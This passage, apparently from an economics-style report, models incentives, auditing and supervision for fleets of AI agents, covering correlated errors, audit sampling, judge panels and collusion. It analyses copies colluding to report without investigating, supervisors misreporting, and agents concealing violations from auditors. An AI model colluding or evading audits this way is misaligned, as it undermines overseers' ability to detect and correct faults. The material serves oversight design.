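As the cost of investigation rises, the principal assigns the agents questions closer to what she already knows. At a cost of 0.316, she would learn nothing new. Ichihashi and colleagues require every agent to investigate, so in practice she would hire fewer agents before the cost got that high.

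A contract that also compared the first agent's report with the second's would be cheaper, but it would create a second equilibrium in which neither agent investigates. The chain prevents this when agents decide separately, because the first agent's pay depends only on its own report and the principal's knowledge. That agent therefore investigates regardless of what the others do. The second agent can then expect the report it has to match to be honest, and the same holds for each later agent.

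This reasoning fails for copies that change their behaviour together. If both copies report A without investigating, the first gets its bonus half the time and the second gets it every time. Together they earn 50% more than two honest agents do after the cost of investigating. Ichihashi and colleagues suggest a small penalty for matching any other agent. This discourages agents from sharing what they find, but copies that always report A have no findings to share.

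The principal can instead compare both copies' reports with her own answer at 0. The second copy then needs a larger bonus because its question is further away. With the same question locations and a cost of 0.05, this raises her total expected payment by 11%, from 0.239 to 0.266. In return, neither copy can gain from what the other reports.

Keeping the assignments secret can remove most of the conflict between information and incentives. Suppose the principal has one agent and already knows the answer to one question, but the agent doesn't know which one. With probability p she gives it that question and pays 2c/p if its answer is right. Otherwise she gives it the most informative question and pays nothing. The agent investigates every time because it can't tell whether a right answer will be paid, and the expected payment is only 2c.

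In Ichihashi and colleagues' scheme for several agents, the principal occasionally sends two agents to the same question without telling them and rewards them for agreeing. Copies that guess alike would agree even without investigating, so for copies the principal should instead use questions she can already answer. If investigating costs c = 0.05 and the chance of such a question is p = 1%, the bonus for a single agent is 10, or 200 times the cost of investigating. The bonus grows without limit as p approaches zero, so how rare these questions can be depends on her budget and the agent's attitude to risk.

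## Choosing the number of agents, their variety and their supervision

A principal can change the number of AI agents far more easily than an employer can change the size of a workforce. In *Monitoring Teams of AI Agents*, Ray (2025) models a principal who chooses the team's size and pay together, and finds that she should respond to riskier conditions mainly by changing the size. The best size depends heavily on how correlated the agents are.

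### Team size and pay

In Ray's model the principal cannot tell what each of her n agents produced. She sees one pooled signal,

y = e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ + noise,

where the noise has variance G(n)σ². Ray assumes that G starts at zero and rises ever more steeply with n, because larger teams are harder to coordinate and to measure. Each agent receives a salary plus a share b of y. As in the linear contract, effort costs ce²/2 and r measures the aversion to risk. A unit of output is worth 1 to the principal.

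1. An extra unit of effort raises y by one unit and earns the agent b, so each agent chooses e = b/c.
2. For a given team size, the best share is the linear contract's formula with the pooled variance in it: b = 1/(1 + rcσ²G(n)). Every agent's pay carries the noise of the whole team, so a larger team needs weaker incentives.
3. The principal's profit is nb/(2c), which equals n/(2c(1 + rcσ²G(n))).
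4. Setting the derivative with respect to n to zero gives

nG′(n) − G(n) = 1/(rcσ²),

where G′ is the slope of G. The left side grows with n, so there is exactly one best size, and it falls when noise, risk aversion or the cost of effort rises.

More noise lowers the best share directly, but it also shrinks the team, which raises the share. Ray proves that the second effect always cancels at least part of the first, and cancels all of it if and only if G is a power function, Anᵞ with γ above 1. Then nG′ = γG, so the condition gives rcσ²G = 1/(γ − 1), and the best share is (γ − 1)/γ whatever r, c and σ² are. The paper's abstract presents constant pay as a general result, but the theorem covers only power functions.

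Liang, Rajan and Ray (2008), in *Optimal Team Size and Monitoring in Organizations*, had already derived these results for human teams, so the mathematics is not specific to AI. They used the results to explain why data on human pay show so little of the trade-off between risk and incentives that the standard model predicts. Models differ on the direction of the effect. *Project Characteristics, Incentives, and Team Production* combines free-riding with monitoring costs and predicts that riskier projects have larger teams.

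### The best size of a correlated team

Ray leaves G general, but correlation between agents gives it a definite form. If each agent's result has noise of variance σ² and any two results have correlation ρ, the variance of their sum is nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ², so

G(n) = (1 − ρ)n + ρn².

In the condition for the best size, the terms in (1 − ρ)n cancel. What remains is ρn² = 1/(rcσ²), or

n* = 1/√(ρrcσ²).

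| Correlation ρ | Best size, rcσ² = 0.01 | Share b | Best size, rcσ² = 0.04 | Share b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no limit | – | no limit | – |
| 0.04 | 50 | 0.40 | 25 | 0.34 |
| 0.39 | 16 | 0.48 | 8 | 0.46 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.50 | 5 | 0.50 |

Without correlation, each additional agent raises profit, although profit approaches a ceiling. At ρ = 0.39, the average correlation Kohli measured between different AI judges, the best team has 16 agents. That figure is only an illustration, because Kohli's judges all answered the same questions, and agents working on different tasks probably share less of their noise.

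The table also shows that a principal can keep incentives strong by reducing the team when noise rises. Suppose the noise quadruples at ρ = 0.39. If the principal keeps all 16 agents, she has to cut their share from 0.48 to 0.19. If she halves the team, the share falls only to 0.46 and her profit is 23% higher than with 16. The share stays exactly constant only at ρ = 1, where G is the power function n².

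Team size is limited because the principal relies on a pooled signal. If she could measure each agent separately, and just as precisely in a large team as in a small one, she could repeat the single-agent contract for any number of agents. The pooled contract also requires large payments. If sixteen agents each receive 0.48 of the team's output, she pays them 7.6 for each unit of output worth 1. She recovers the difference by charging each agent a fee. An agent without wealth could not pay the fee, but a training reward can include it as a deduction.

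Ray's agents also decide separately. A developer could instead select among whole versions of a model by what each copy earns. A version that works harder then raises y by n units for every unit of effort per copy, so a share of about 1/n has nearly the same effect as giving a single agent the full value of its output. With 16 copies and c = 1, profit rises from 3.8 to almost 8, the most that 16 agents could produce, and there is no longer a limit on the best team size. Correlated luck is therefore a reason to keep the team small, but a common policy can remove that reason if the developer takes the whole fleet's results into account when selecting.

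### A supervisor with its own incentives

Ray then replaces the fixed measuring system with a supervisory agent, which may be an AI system. If the supervisor chooses monitoring level m, it bears a cost of km and the variance of the signal falls to G(n)σ²/m. The principal cannot observe m, so she pays the supervisor a salary plus a share β of y.

Monitoring does not raise the supervisor's average pay. It only makes that pay less variable, and a supervisor that dislikes risk will spend resources on this. It chooses

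m = βσ√(rG(n)/(2k)).

Giving the supervisor a larger share β induces more monitoring, which reduces every worker's risk but takes more effort and exposes the supervisor to more risk. If S is the sum of the workers' squared shares, the total cost of monitoring and risk is proportional to β + S/(2β). This is smallest at β = √(S/2), which equals b√(n/2) for n identical workers with share b each. With 16 such workers, the supervisor's share should be about 2.8 times a worker's.

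In Ray's model, the principal lowers the supervisor's share when measurement becomes noisier, because she also shrinks the team, and a smaller team needs less supervision. If G is a power function, the workers' share stays constant while the supervisor's changes.

Better supervisors should oversee better workers. Take G = n², the case of perfectly correlated noise. The principal's profit at the best team size is then

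1/(128c³krσ²).

Halving k, the supervisor's cost of monitoring, doubles both the best team size and the profit. Suppose rσ² = 0.01, and the principal has two supervisors, with k = 0.1 and k = 0.2, and two types of worker, with c = 1 and c = 2. Pairing the better supervisor with the better workers earns 7.8 from that team and 0.5 from the other. Swapping the supervisors earns 3.9 from the better workers and 1.0 from the others. The better supervisor doubles the profit of whichever team it joins, so it should join the more profitable one. The example ignores what better agents cost. In this case, hiring a supervisor is worthwhile only if doing so more than doubles the best team size compared with the fixed system.

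Ray's supervisor reduces all the noise in the signal by the same factor, but a supervisor that only checks each agent's work more carefully would reduce only the individual part. With 16 agents and ρ = 0.39, the common part is 91% of the variance, so perfect checking would remove only 9%. To remove more, the supervisor has to find out how hard the whole batch of tasks was. Ray's supervisor also cannot misreport, whereas a real one that received a share of the output it measured would gain by overstating it.

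### Whether AI agents dislike risk

These results all depend on r being positive. If r is zero, the principal should give every agent the full value of its output, no team is too large, and the supervisor does no monitoring. Ray argues that a machine may dislike variable payoffs because a very low payoff could exhaust its computing budget and shut it down, and suggests reading r as a preference for safety.

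Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, measured how language models choose between gambles. One choice was between a sure payment of 5 to 15 tokens and a gamble that paid 20 tokens or nothing with equal probability. A risk-neutral model switches to the sure payment at about 10 tokens. GPT-5.6 Sol switched very close to 10, regardless of who would receive the tokens. Claude Opus 5 switched at 9.1 when the tokens were its own and at 8.0 when they belonged to a person. Claude Opus 5.5 was even more cautious and often refused to choose.

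Mikaelson and colleagues also tested a condition close to Ray's argument about computing budgets. They told the models that their final number of tokens would determine how many extra processor cores they received. This made Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 more cautious but had no effect on GPT-5.6 Sol or Gemini 3.8 Flash. So the argument may hold for some models, but it does not hold for AI agents in general.

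A constant r does not fit the cautious models either. As the average value of a dollar gamble rose from $10 to $10 million, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash increased their discount for risk from about 5% to about 15%. In Ray's model, where r is constant, an agent that applied a 5% discount at $10 would apply 48% at $1,000. These choices were also hypothetical, and Mikaelson and colleagues warn that they may not predict how models behave as agents. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) also describes attitudes that differ from model to model. To use Ray's formula, a principal would therefore have to estimate r for the model she runs.

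She can also limit the team for a reason that has nothing to do with risk aversion, which is that agents cost money. Suppose she averages n answers to one question, loses an amount equal to the variance of the average, and pays F per answer. The best number is then

√((1 − ρ)σ²/F).

With σ² = 1 and F = 0.001, this is 32 answers at ρ = 0, 25 at ρ = 0.39 and 14 at ρ = 0.8. Correlation still favours a smaller team, but much less strongly than in Ray's model.

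### One model family or two

Instead of accepting a given ρ, the principal can lower it by mixing models. Let ρ_w be the correlation between agents within a family of related models and ρ_b the correlation between agents from different families. If all N agents come from one family, the variance of their average is, as before,

σ²(ρ_w + (1 − ρ_w)/N).

If half come from each of two equally good families, it is

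σ²((ρ_w + ρ_b)/2 + (1 − ρ_w)/N).

Adding a second family reduces the variance by σ²(ρ_w − ρ_b)/2, whatever the size of the fleet. This is half of the total reduction that variety can provide, and a third family adds another sixth of that total. Adding more families cannot bring the variance below ρ_bσ².

*Hidden Clones* (Bugaud, 2026) measured both correlations for 17 visual question-answering models from eight families. Chen's figures, given earlier, for copies of one model and for different models allow the same calculation for a fleet of copies. Both rows below are for ten agents with σ² = 1.

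| Source of the correlations | ρ_w | ρ_b | Variance, one family | Variance, two families | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bugaud, related models | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 10% |
| Chen, copies | 0.80 | 0.42 | 0.82 | 0.63 | 23% |

Variety therefore helps a principal more when all the agents are copies of one model than when they already run on several related models. Using different brands does not guarantee variety. Tieman and Markou chose groups of five models by how differently they wrote, and compared them with equally capable groups. Under majority vote, the diverse groups gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, and the other groups gave 12.7. *Which Models Work Well Together?* (2026) also reports that choosing models with less similar errors gave better results than simply choosing the most accurate ones.

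### When the second model is weaker

The second family is often less accurate than the first. Suppose its typical error is s times as large, and the fleet is large enough for errors specific to each agent to average out. A plain average over both families is then better than the first family alone only if s is below 1.11 with Bugaud's correlations, or 1.28 with Chen's. If the principal knows the error sizes and correlations, she can give the weaker family less weight, and it then helps as long as s is below ρ_w/ρ_b, which is 1.26 for Bugaud and 1.90 for Chen. If s is above that ratio, she should leave the weaker family out.

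Majority voting has the same problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right. Weighting the votes better recovers little of such losses. Established weighting methods closed at most 11% of the gap between Kohli's panel and independent judges, even when they could use the correct answers.

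Bugaud tried giving each model family one vote, so that a family with five models could not outvote the rest. On 2.5% of the questions in one test, the best model was right but the usual weighted vote was wrong. Family voting got 26% of these right, which added 0.65 points to overall accuracy. But it also gave weak families more influence, which lowered accuracy by 1.5 points on the easy questions. These made up almost half the test, so the loss roughly cancelled the gain. Only versions that also gave better families more weight beat the usual vote, by up to half a point on that test.

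A principal may instead have another model read several answers and write its own. Kim (2026), in *Where Do LLM Ensemble Gains Come From?*, tested one such model on 200 questions. It answered 46.5% correctly without help, 41.5% after reading three answers from a weaker panel and 62.0% after reading three from a stronger one. Reading only one answer from the stronger panel raised its accuracy to 55.3%, so more than half of the improvement came from the quality of the answers rather than their number. The stronger panel was also allowed to reason at much greater length, so the difference between the panels may not be due to the models alone.

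If the principal picks one answer instead of averaging, the value of variety depends on how well she picks. Suppose a strong model is right on 80% of questions, a weaker one on 70%, and both on 62%. Exactly one is right on 26% of questions. If she picks the right answer in those cases with probability p, her accuracy is 0.62 + 0.26p, which is better than the strong model alone only if p exceeds 0.69. Two copies of the strong model with an error correlation of 0.8 would give an accuracy of 0.768 + 0.064p, so the mixed pair is better than the copies only if p exceeds 0.76.

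*When Agents Disagree* (2026) derives a threshold of this kind and uses it to explain why some studies found variety helpful and others found it harmful. In its exploratory results, adding a much weaker model to a strong, varied team was associated with better results at lower cost. *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* (2025) concludes that mixing helps when the models are about equally good overall but have different strengths. In *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026), mixed teams of four or more agents outscored teams built from the best single model on formal logic problems, by up to 14 points with eight agents. A principal therefore has good reason to try a second model of similar quality, but should test the mixed fleet on tasks with known answers before relying on it.

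### Many choices from one ranking

Similar agents cause a different problem when they choose from a common list and cannot all take the same item. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) studies two firms that each hire one candidate. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own evaluators, whose mistakes are independent of the other firm's, or use an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available.

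If two firms hire from the same pool using the same algorithm's ranking, the firm that hires second gets the algorithm's second choice. If that firm ranks the candidates independently instead, it gets its own first choice whenever the two rankings disagree about who is best. In many standard models of ranking errors, that first choice is better on average than the shared ranking's second choice. Two independent rankings can therefore produce better hires than one shared ranking, even when the shared ranking is slightly more accurate.

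Suppose three candidates are worth 100, 50 and 0. The firms' own evaluators put the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the algorithm 59%. The rankings follow the Mallows model, in which each pair of candidates in the wrong order makes a ranking less likely by a constant factor. A firm's average hire is then worth the following:

| | Other firm uses its own evaluators | Other firm uses the algorithm |
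|---|---|---|
| Own evaluators | 62.1 | 61.5 |
| Algorithm | 63.6 | 61.7 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other does, but when both use it they get 61.7 instead of 62.1. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that in the Mallows model, whatever the candidates are worth, some level of accuracy produces this result. The loss is below 1% here and about 4% in one of their examples, which uses a different model of errors.

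A single principal does not face the firms' dilemma, because both hires are hers. In this example, she does best with one agent that uses the algorithm and one that uses an independent ranking. Together they produce a total of 125.1, compared with 124.1 for two independent rankings and 123.3 for two copies of the algorithm. The same reasoning applies when she assigns agents different leads from one list of research ideas or suspected software faults.

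Monoculture is not always harmful. If the algorithm is much more accurate than the alternatives, everyone should use it. In the Plackett-Luce model, another standard model of ranking, an independent ranking has no advantage over a shared one of equal accuracy. Kleinberg and Raghavan even found that the shared ranking was better with 15 candidates and one type of random error. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a limit on the welfare loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk there. Kleinberg and Raghavan point out that simulation can test whether their conditions hold in a particular case. This is fairly easy for a principal with AI agents, because she can have copies of each model rank past cases repeatedly and compare what mixed and uniform fleets would have chosen.

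## Auditing a fleet whose members fail together

A principal who cannot examine all her agents' work can examine some of it at random and punish any misconduct she finds. Suppose that misconduct gains an agent g, that she audits the agent with probability p, and that misconduct costs it a sanction S if an audit reveals it. The agent then has no reason to misbehave if

pS ≥ g.

If she audits one agent in ten, the sanction must be at least ten times the gain.

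Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, trace this reasoning to the economist Gary Becker, who in 1968 described criminals as weighing the gain from a crime against the probability and severity of punishment. Models of auditing differ on whether the auditor can commit to a rule in advance. In inspection games, which Melvin Dresher analysed in 1962 for arms control agreements, the inspector decides whether to inspect while the other side decides whether to cheat. In models of costly verification, which Robert Townsend introduced in 1979, a principal such as a lender commits to a rule for when she will pay to check a report. Border and Sobel (1987) and Mookherjee and Png (1989) extended these models to random audits.

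### What twenty audits reveal

Suppose a principal runs 10,000 agents and can audit only 20, so each agent has a 0.2% chance of being audited. Even if audits always detect misconduct, the sanction must be 500 times the gain to deter it. If audits detect misconduct only a fifth of the time, the sanction must be 2,500 times the gain.

If faults are independent and 2,000 of the 10,000 agents have one, 20 perfect audits will find about four faulty agents. If the principal finds four, she can infer that between 6% and 44% of the fleet is faulty, but she can't tell which of the other 9,980 agents to correct.

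Now suppose that all the agents are copies with the same fault, and that each audit finds it with probability 0.2, because only a fifth of tasks trigger it. The probability that at least one of the 20 audits finds it is

1 − 0.8²⁰ ≈ 0.99.

This formula does not depend on the size of the fleet. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) uses the same calculation to plan audits of whether research staff still understand the work that AI produces for them. If staff would fail 25% of these audits, 17 audits per quarter give a 99% chance of finding at least one failure.

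A shared fault also reduces the sanction needed for deterrence, provided that the principal applies it to every copy. The shared policy then has a 99% chance of being detected, so a sanction just above the gain is enough. If she penalises only the copies she caught, each copy still needs a sanction of 2,500 times the gain. The smaller sanction also works only if the developer selects between whole versions of the model instead of crediting each attempt separately.

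The drawback is that a shared fault damages the whole fleet until an audit finds it. The table compares two fleets in which each agent has a 1% chance of being faulty. As before, an audit finds a fault with probability 0.2, and the principal then corrects every agent that has it.

| | Independent faults | One shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of faulty agents | 100 | 100 |
| Typical outcome | 80 to 120 faulty agents | None, with a 1% chance of 10,000 |
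| Average number still faulty after 20 audits | 99.96 | 1.2 |

Auditing barely reduces expected harm in the first fleet, whose agents fail independently, but removes 99% of it in the second, whose agents fail together. However, a firm that can tolerate 100 faulty agents may not survive a day with 10,000.

Audits are also less likely to find a shared fault that tasks rarely trigger. If each audit examines one task, the chance of finding the fault depends on how often tasks trigger it.

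| Share of tasks that trigger the fault | Chance that 20 audits find it | Audits needed for a 99% chance | Failures per 10,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 99% | 21 | 2,000 |
| 5% | 64% | 90 | 500 |
| 1% | 18% | 459 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 2% | 4,603 | 10 |

Twenty audits will usually miss a fault that occurs in one task in a thousand, yet a fleet of 10,000 agents that each complete one task a day will commit it about ten times a day. The principal can improve her chances of catching it by deliberately auditing unusual tasks. *Comprehension Audits* recommends that auditors choose some cases by judgement or from automated warning signs and draw others at random to track trends.

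An auditor can pick the right task and still miss a fault, because the model's behaviour varies by chance from run to run. In *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026), an agent handling a change request did damage in 4 of 32 runs. At that rate, a single test run would miss the fault seven times out of eight, and eight runs in a row would all be clean 34% of the time. Many of the other tasks in the study had only eight runs, all without damage, which is consistent with a true damage rate as high as 37%. Passing a task once is therefore weak evidence that the other copies will do it safely.

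An auditor can also use one finding to check the rest of the fleet. *TestJack* (2026) describes a method for auditing solutions that AI agents submitted to coding benchmarks. The auditor picks a solution at random, looks for a defect and writes a test that exposes it, then runs that test on every other solution to the same task and rejects those that fail. If 2,000 solutions are defective but contain only five different defects, about five successful audits can catch them all. The method can still miss a defect that occurs only in solutions the auditor never sampled.

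### Auditors with the same blind spot

The figure of 0.99 depends on each audit having an independent chance of finding the fault. This is reasonable if audits miss the fault only because most tasks don't trigger it. But if the auditor cannot recognise the fault, all twenty audits will miss it. For example, an auditor that runs on the same model as the agents may misread a rule in the same way they do.

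*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) models this with a method that engineers use for backup systems that can fail from a single cause. Suppose a fraction β of faults lies in a blind spot that all the auditors share, and each auditor independently misses any other fault with probability q. The share of faults that escape k auditors is then

β + (1 − β)qᵏ.

As with questions that every model gets wrong, adding auditors shrinks only the second term, so the detection rate cannot exceed 1 − β. The table uses β = 5% and q = 30%.

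| Auditors | Share of faults that escape |
|---|---|
| 1 | 33.5% |
| 2 | 13.6% |
| 3 | 7.6% |
| 10 | 5.0% |
| 3, plus an unrelated one that misses half of all faults | 3.8% |

The unrelated auditor is worse than any of the others on its own, but adding it to three of them helps more than adding seven more like those three. The blind spot also limits repeated audits. The chance that 20 audits find the shared fault is 0.99 with no blind spot and 0.94 with β = 5%, and further audits by the same auditors cannot raise the second figure above 0.95.

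The ceiling is exact only if the auditors are certain to miss the faults in the blind spot. If each had even a 2% chance of noticing such a fault, independently of the others, at least one of a hundred auditors would find it 87% of the time. Engineers use the term beta factor for the share of a single auditor's misses that come from the common cause. Here it is 5/33.5, or 15%. A principal who looked only at how often one auditor fails would therefore see mostly misses that a second auditor could correct.

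To estimate β, she can plant known faults and count how many escape every auditor. If at least one auditor catches each of 300 planted faults, she can be 95% confident that β is below 1% for faults of that kind. Faults she didn't think to plant may be more likely to escape every auditor. Chen uses a similar count of shared failures to calculate the most that a system combining several models could gain over the best single model, before anyone builds the system. Chen's results suggest that shared failures are not rare in programming, since all the models failed on 7.9% of the tasks when Chen graded their programs by running them. However, a model that cannot write a correct program may still be able to spot an error in one.

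### Choosing the highest score

Auditors often give scores instead of a verdict, and a principal may keep whichever response scores best. This favours responses that the judges overrate. Afrin and Shihab analyse how much a panel of judges helps. In a simple version of their model, judge j's error on a response is c + u_j, where c is the same for all the judges and u_j is specific to one of them. As before, averaging shrinks only the individual part, so the average score of J judges has an error variance of

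Var(c) + Var(u)/J,

while their expected disagreement, measured as the spread of their scores around the average, is

Var(u) × (J − 1)/J.

Since disagreement reflects only the individual errors, agreement can be misleading, as two panels of four judges illustrate.

| | Var(c) | Var(u) | Error variance of the average | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.93 | 0.08 |
| Panel B | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.68 |

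The average of panel A's judges has almost three times the error variance of panel B's, although panel A looks more reliable because its judges nearly always agree.

Some shared errors don't change which response is selected. If the judges overrate every response to a prompt by the same amount, the average score is too high but the same response still wins. Shared errors are dangerous when they affect only some of the responses.

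Afrin and Shihab then bound the damage when a system generates K responses and keeps the one with the highest average score. Let v be the variance of the average error. If large errors are no more common than under a normal distribution, the winning score overstates the response's quality on average by at most

√(2v ln K),

apart from any error common to all the responses. The winner's quality falls short of the best response's by at most twice this amount. Suppose each judge's errors have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.5. With four judges, the bound on the overstatement is 2.1 for 32 responses and 3.4 for 10,000. Adding any number of similar judges lowers the second figure only to 3.0, whereas enough independent judges could bring it close to zero. The bound grows slowly with K, so choosing among many copies' answers to one task is not much riskier than choosing among a few dozen.

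The guarantee also covers a search that adapts to earlier scores, but only if the judges remain equally reliable on the new responses. Training a policy against the judges can break this condition, so the guarantee does not cover a fleet whose shared policy keeps learning from them.

In simulations of 120 combinations of panel size, correlation and number of responses, the average results never exceeded the bounds. The loss in quality from selection was at most 12% of its bound, so the bound was much larger than the actual loss. Afrin and Shihab also tested every combination of five real judges on school mathematics problems, with 32 answers to each problem from a small language model. The full panel of five picked a correct answer on 10% of the test problems, although 37% of the problems had at least one correct answer. Compared with the average single judge, the panel picked a correct answer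 2.8 percentage points more often and overstated the quality of its choices by less. None of the more elaborate ways of combining the scores picked correct answers detectably more often than a plain average.

Measuring the shared error requires an outside standard. If the principal treats a stronger judge as correct, that judge's mistakes look like an error that the whole panel shares. Afrin and Shihab prove that two outside standards solve this problem if their mistakes are unrelated to each other and to the panel's. Such standards are hard to find where no exact check exists. Two reference judges from different model families had a correlation of 0.42 on the mathematics problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where they tended to rank responses in opposite ways. Afrin and Shihab also had too little data to certify a real panel with their method. They used 80 problems and estimate that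 a useful guarantee would need about 100,000 pairs of responses.

### When auditing itself needs an incentive

The condition pS ≥ g takes the audit probability as given. But audits cost money, and an auditor that expects to find nothing has little reason to carry them out. Agarwal and colleagues therefore treat the agent and the auditor as two players that both respond to incentives. Suppose the auditor earns C for catching misconduct, loses F for auditing an agent that complied, and pays A for each audit. If agents comply with probability a, auditing is worthwhile only if

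(1 − a)C − aF > A.

If neither side can commit in advance, the only equilibrium is one in which both choose at random:

a = (C − A)/(C + F) and p = g/S.

The sanction affects only how often the auditor audits. With C = 5, A = 1, F = 0 and g = 1, agents comply 80% of the time. Raising the sanction from 10 to 100 reduces audits from 10% of cases to 1%, but compliance stays at 80%. To raise compliance, the principal has to change the auditor's incentives. If the auditor earns 20 for a catch instead of 5, compliance rises to 95%.

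A principal who can commit to an audit rate avoids this result. With a sanction of 10, she can announce that slightly more than 10% of cases will be audited at random, and the agents will then always comply. She has to keep paying for audits that find nothing, and she will be tempted to stop. The temptation is weaker when the agents are copies, because a few audits can cover a fleet of any size. Catching a violation is also worth more to her, because she can then correct every copy, and she can pass some of that value on to the auditor.

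Agarwal and colleagues point out that players who learn gradually may never settle at the equilibrium. They propose changing the rewards during training and tested this on a coding model with 7 billion parameters. One copy of the model, the solver, wrote a program or declined to answer. A second copy, the auditor, could write a test meant to make the program fail. After each round of training, a controller chose one of eight sets of rewards for the solver and auditor, favouring those that had produced good results.

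The share of problems on which the solver submitted a wrong program fell from 62% to 29%. It stayed at about 60% when the rewards were fixed or the solver trained alone. On a separate benchmark, the solver submitted wrong programs for 57% of tasks, compared with 84% under one of the fixed schemes, but it declined to answer much more often and solved fewer tasks. It also did worse on this benchmark than the original model by the measure the controller had been maximising, which gives little credit for declining. Each method had only one training run. Since training with an auditor under fixed rewards did not help, the experiment supports adjusting the rewards more than it supports auditing itself.

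They also propose, but did not test, a procedure that guards against a weak auditor. A more expensive judge, such as a human, examines every answer that the auditor flags and a random sample of the rest. A miss that the sample exposes can then cost both the solver and the auditor. If the solver's own answers and intentions always match, the deterrence condition becomes

S × (q_w t − q_c f) ≥ g,

where q_w and q_c are the chances that a wrong and a correct answer reach the judge, and t and f are the chances that the judge then condemns them. Suppose the auditor flags 60% of wrong answers and the judge samples 5% of the unflagged ones, so that q_w = 0.62. With q_c = 0.1, t = 0.9 and f = 0.2, the sanction must be 1.9 times the gain. For a fault in the auditor's blind spot, q_w is only 0.05, and the sanction must be 40 times the gain.

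Random sampling is still very good at finding such a fault in a large fleet. If 10,000 copies give one answer each and 1% of the answers contain the fault, a judge that reviews about 500 answers at random has about a 99% chance of flagging at least one faulty answer. This works only if the judge does not have the same blind spot.

### Whether the principal will carry out the threat

After an audit finds a shared fault, the principal can correct the model or withdraw it, and either step affects every copy at once. Correction is easier because the fleet can keep working until the new version is ready. It also removes the fault, so the principal relies less on deterrence than an employer does.

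Withdrawing the fleet matters when the principal cannot correct the fault, or when the threat is aimed at the company that supplies the model. Su sets three requirements for an incentive: the principal can set it and the agent can observe it, it depends on verified outcomes, and it changes the agent's options or payoffs. A threat of withdrawal fails the last requirement if everyone knows the principal cannot manage without the fleet.

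Bank regulators face a similar difficulty. In *Too many to fail*, Acharya and Yorulmazer (2007) study two banks that each choose which of two industries to lend to. If they choose the same industry, they succeed or fail together. When one bank fails alone, the regulator lets the survivor buy it. When both fail, she has to rescue them or sell them to outsiders, who run banks less well.

Suppose each bank has insured deposits of 100 and fails with probability 10%. A failed bank is worth 60 to another bank and 40 to outsiders, and raising public money costs the economy 20% of the amount raised.

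1. If both banks fail, rescuing them requires 200 of public money, at a cost of 40. Selling them to outsiders wastes 20 of value per bank. It brings in 80, so the regulator needs only 120 of public money, which costs another 24. The total is 64, so she rescues them.
2. She can take some of the rescued banks' shares as a punishment, but owners with too small a stake run a bank badly. If they must keep 75%, a rescue is worth 45 to the owners of each bank.
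3. A bank that survives alone can buy the other at the outsiders' price of 40 and gains only 20. Both banks therefore prefer to lend to the same industry, which raises the chance that they fail together from 1% to 10%.
4. The average cost to the economy is then 4.0. If the regulator could bind herself to sell both banks whenever both failed, they would choose different industries and the average cost would be 2.8.

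But once both banks have failed, selling them costs 64 and rescuing them costs 40, so nobody believes the promise. *Bailouts, Time Inconsistency, and Optimal Regulation* (Chari and Kehoe, 2013) finds the same conflict in a model where costly bankruptcy gives managers an incentive to perform. A government that could commit would leave private contracts alone, but without commitment that policy is not credible.

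Evidence on bank closures fits the first part of this argument. Acharya and Yorulmazer cite a survey of 104 failed banks in 24 countries, which found that governments rescued 73 of them. They also cite a study of 21 emerging markets, which found that governments were slower to act against a failing bank when other banks were also weak. They know of no direct evidence that the prospect of a rescue makes banks take similar risks.

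The comparison with AI agents holds best for the principal's decision after a failure. If a few agents fail, others can take over their work, just as a surviving bank can take over a failed one, but if every copy fails, none are left to do so. Suppose a fleet produces 100 units a day, a fault reduces this to 70, and a corrected version will be ready in 20 days. The principal can keep the faulty fleet running until then, or withdraw it now and have a different model producing 100 a day after 10 days. She keeps the faulty fleet because it yields 1,400 over the 20 days, while withdrawing it yields 1,000.

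The comparison with banks is weaker at explaining why the agents are alike. Banks choose similar loans partly because they expect a rescue, whereas copies are alike because the principal chose to run one model. Companies that supply models are more like the banks. In Acharya and Yorulmazer's model, a small bank has more reason to imitate a large one than the reverse, because it cannot afford to buy the large bank and gains from a rescue when both fail. A small supplier could benefit similarly by building on the market leader's model, because customers would find it hardest to drop the supplier when the obvious replacement had the same fault.

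Unlike the regulator in the model, a principal can arrange for a survivor in advance. In the example, a standby model that could immediately do half the fleet's work would raise the yield of withdrawal to 1,500 and make the threat credible. Any standby that can do more than 40% of the work is enough, provided it does not share the fleet's fault.

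## Collusion and imitation among agents

An audit may show that several agents broke the same rule without showing how they came to do it. They may have agreed to break it, one may have started and the others imitated it, or each may have made the same decision separately, because copies of one model tend to reason alike. These cases need different remedies, because restricting what agents can send each other hinders agreement and imitation but has no effect on agents that reach the same decision separately.

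### Agreements the principal cannot see

*Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985) considers a principal who hires a supervisor to check a worker who makes pieces, some of them faulty. The principal sees only that the pieces arrive, while the supervisor inspects a sample and reports the faults. If the principal can observe every payment between the supervisor and the worker, she can give the supervisor a fixed wage, which leaves it no reason to lie.

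Hidden payments between the worker and the supervisor change this. Suppose the worker loses a bonus of 10 for each reported fault. The two can conceal the fault and share the 10. If the principal offers the supervisor 10 for each fault it reports, the pair receives the same total whether or not the supervisor reports the fault, so together they lose nothing when the worker is careless. Tirole concludes that in this extreme case the supervisor is useless and the principal would not hire one. To make supervision worthwhile, the principal needs to base the supervisor's pay on another sign of quality, such as later complaints from customers.

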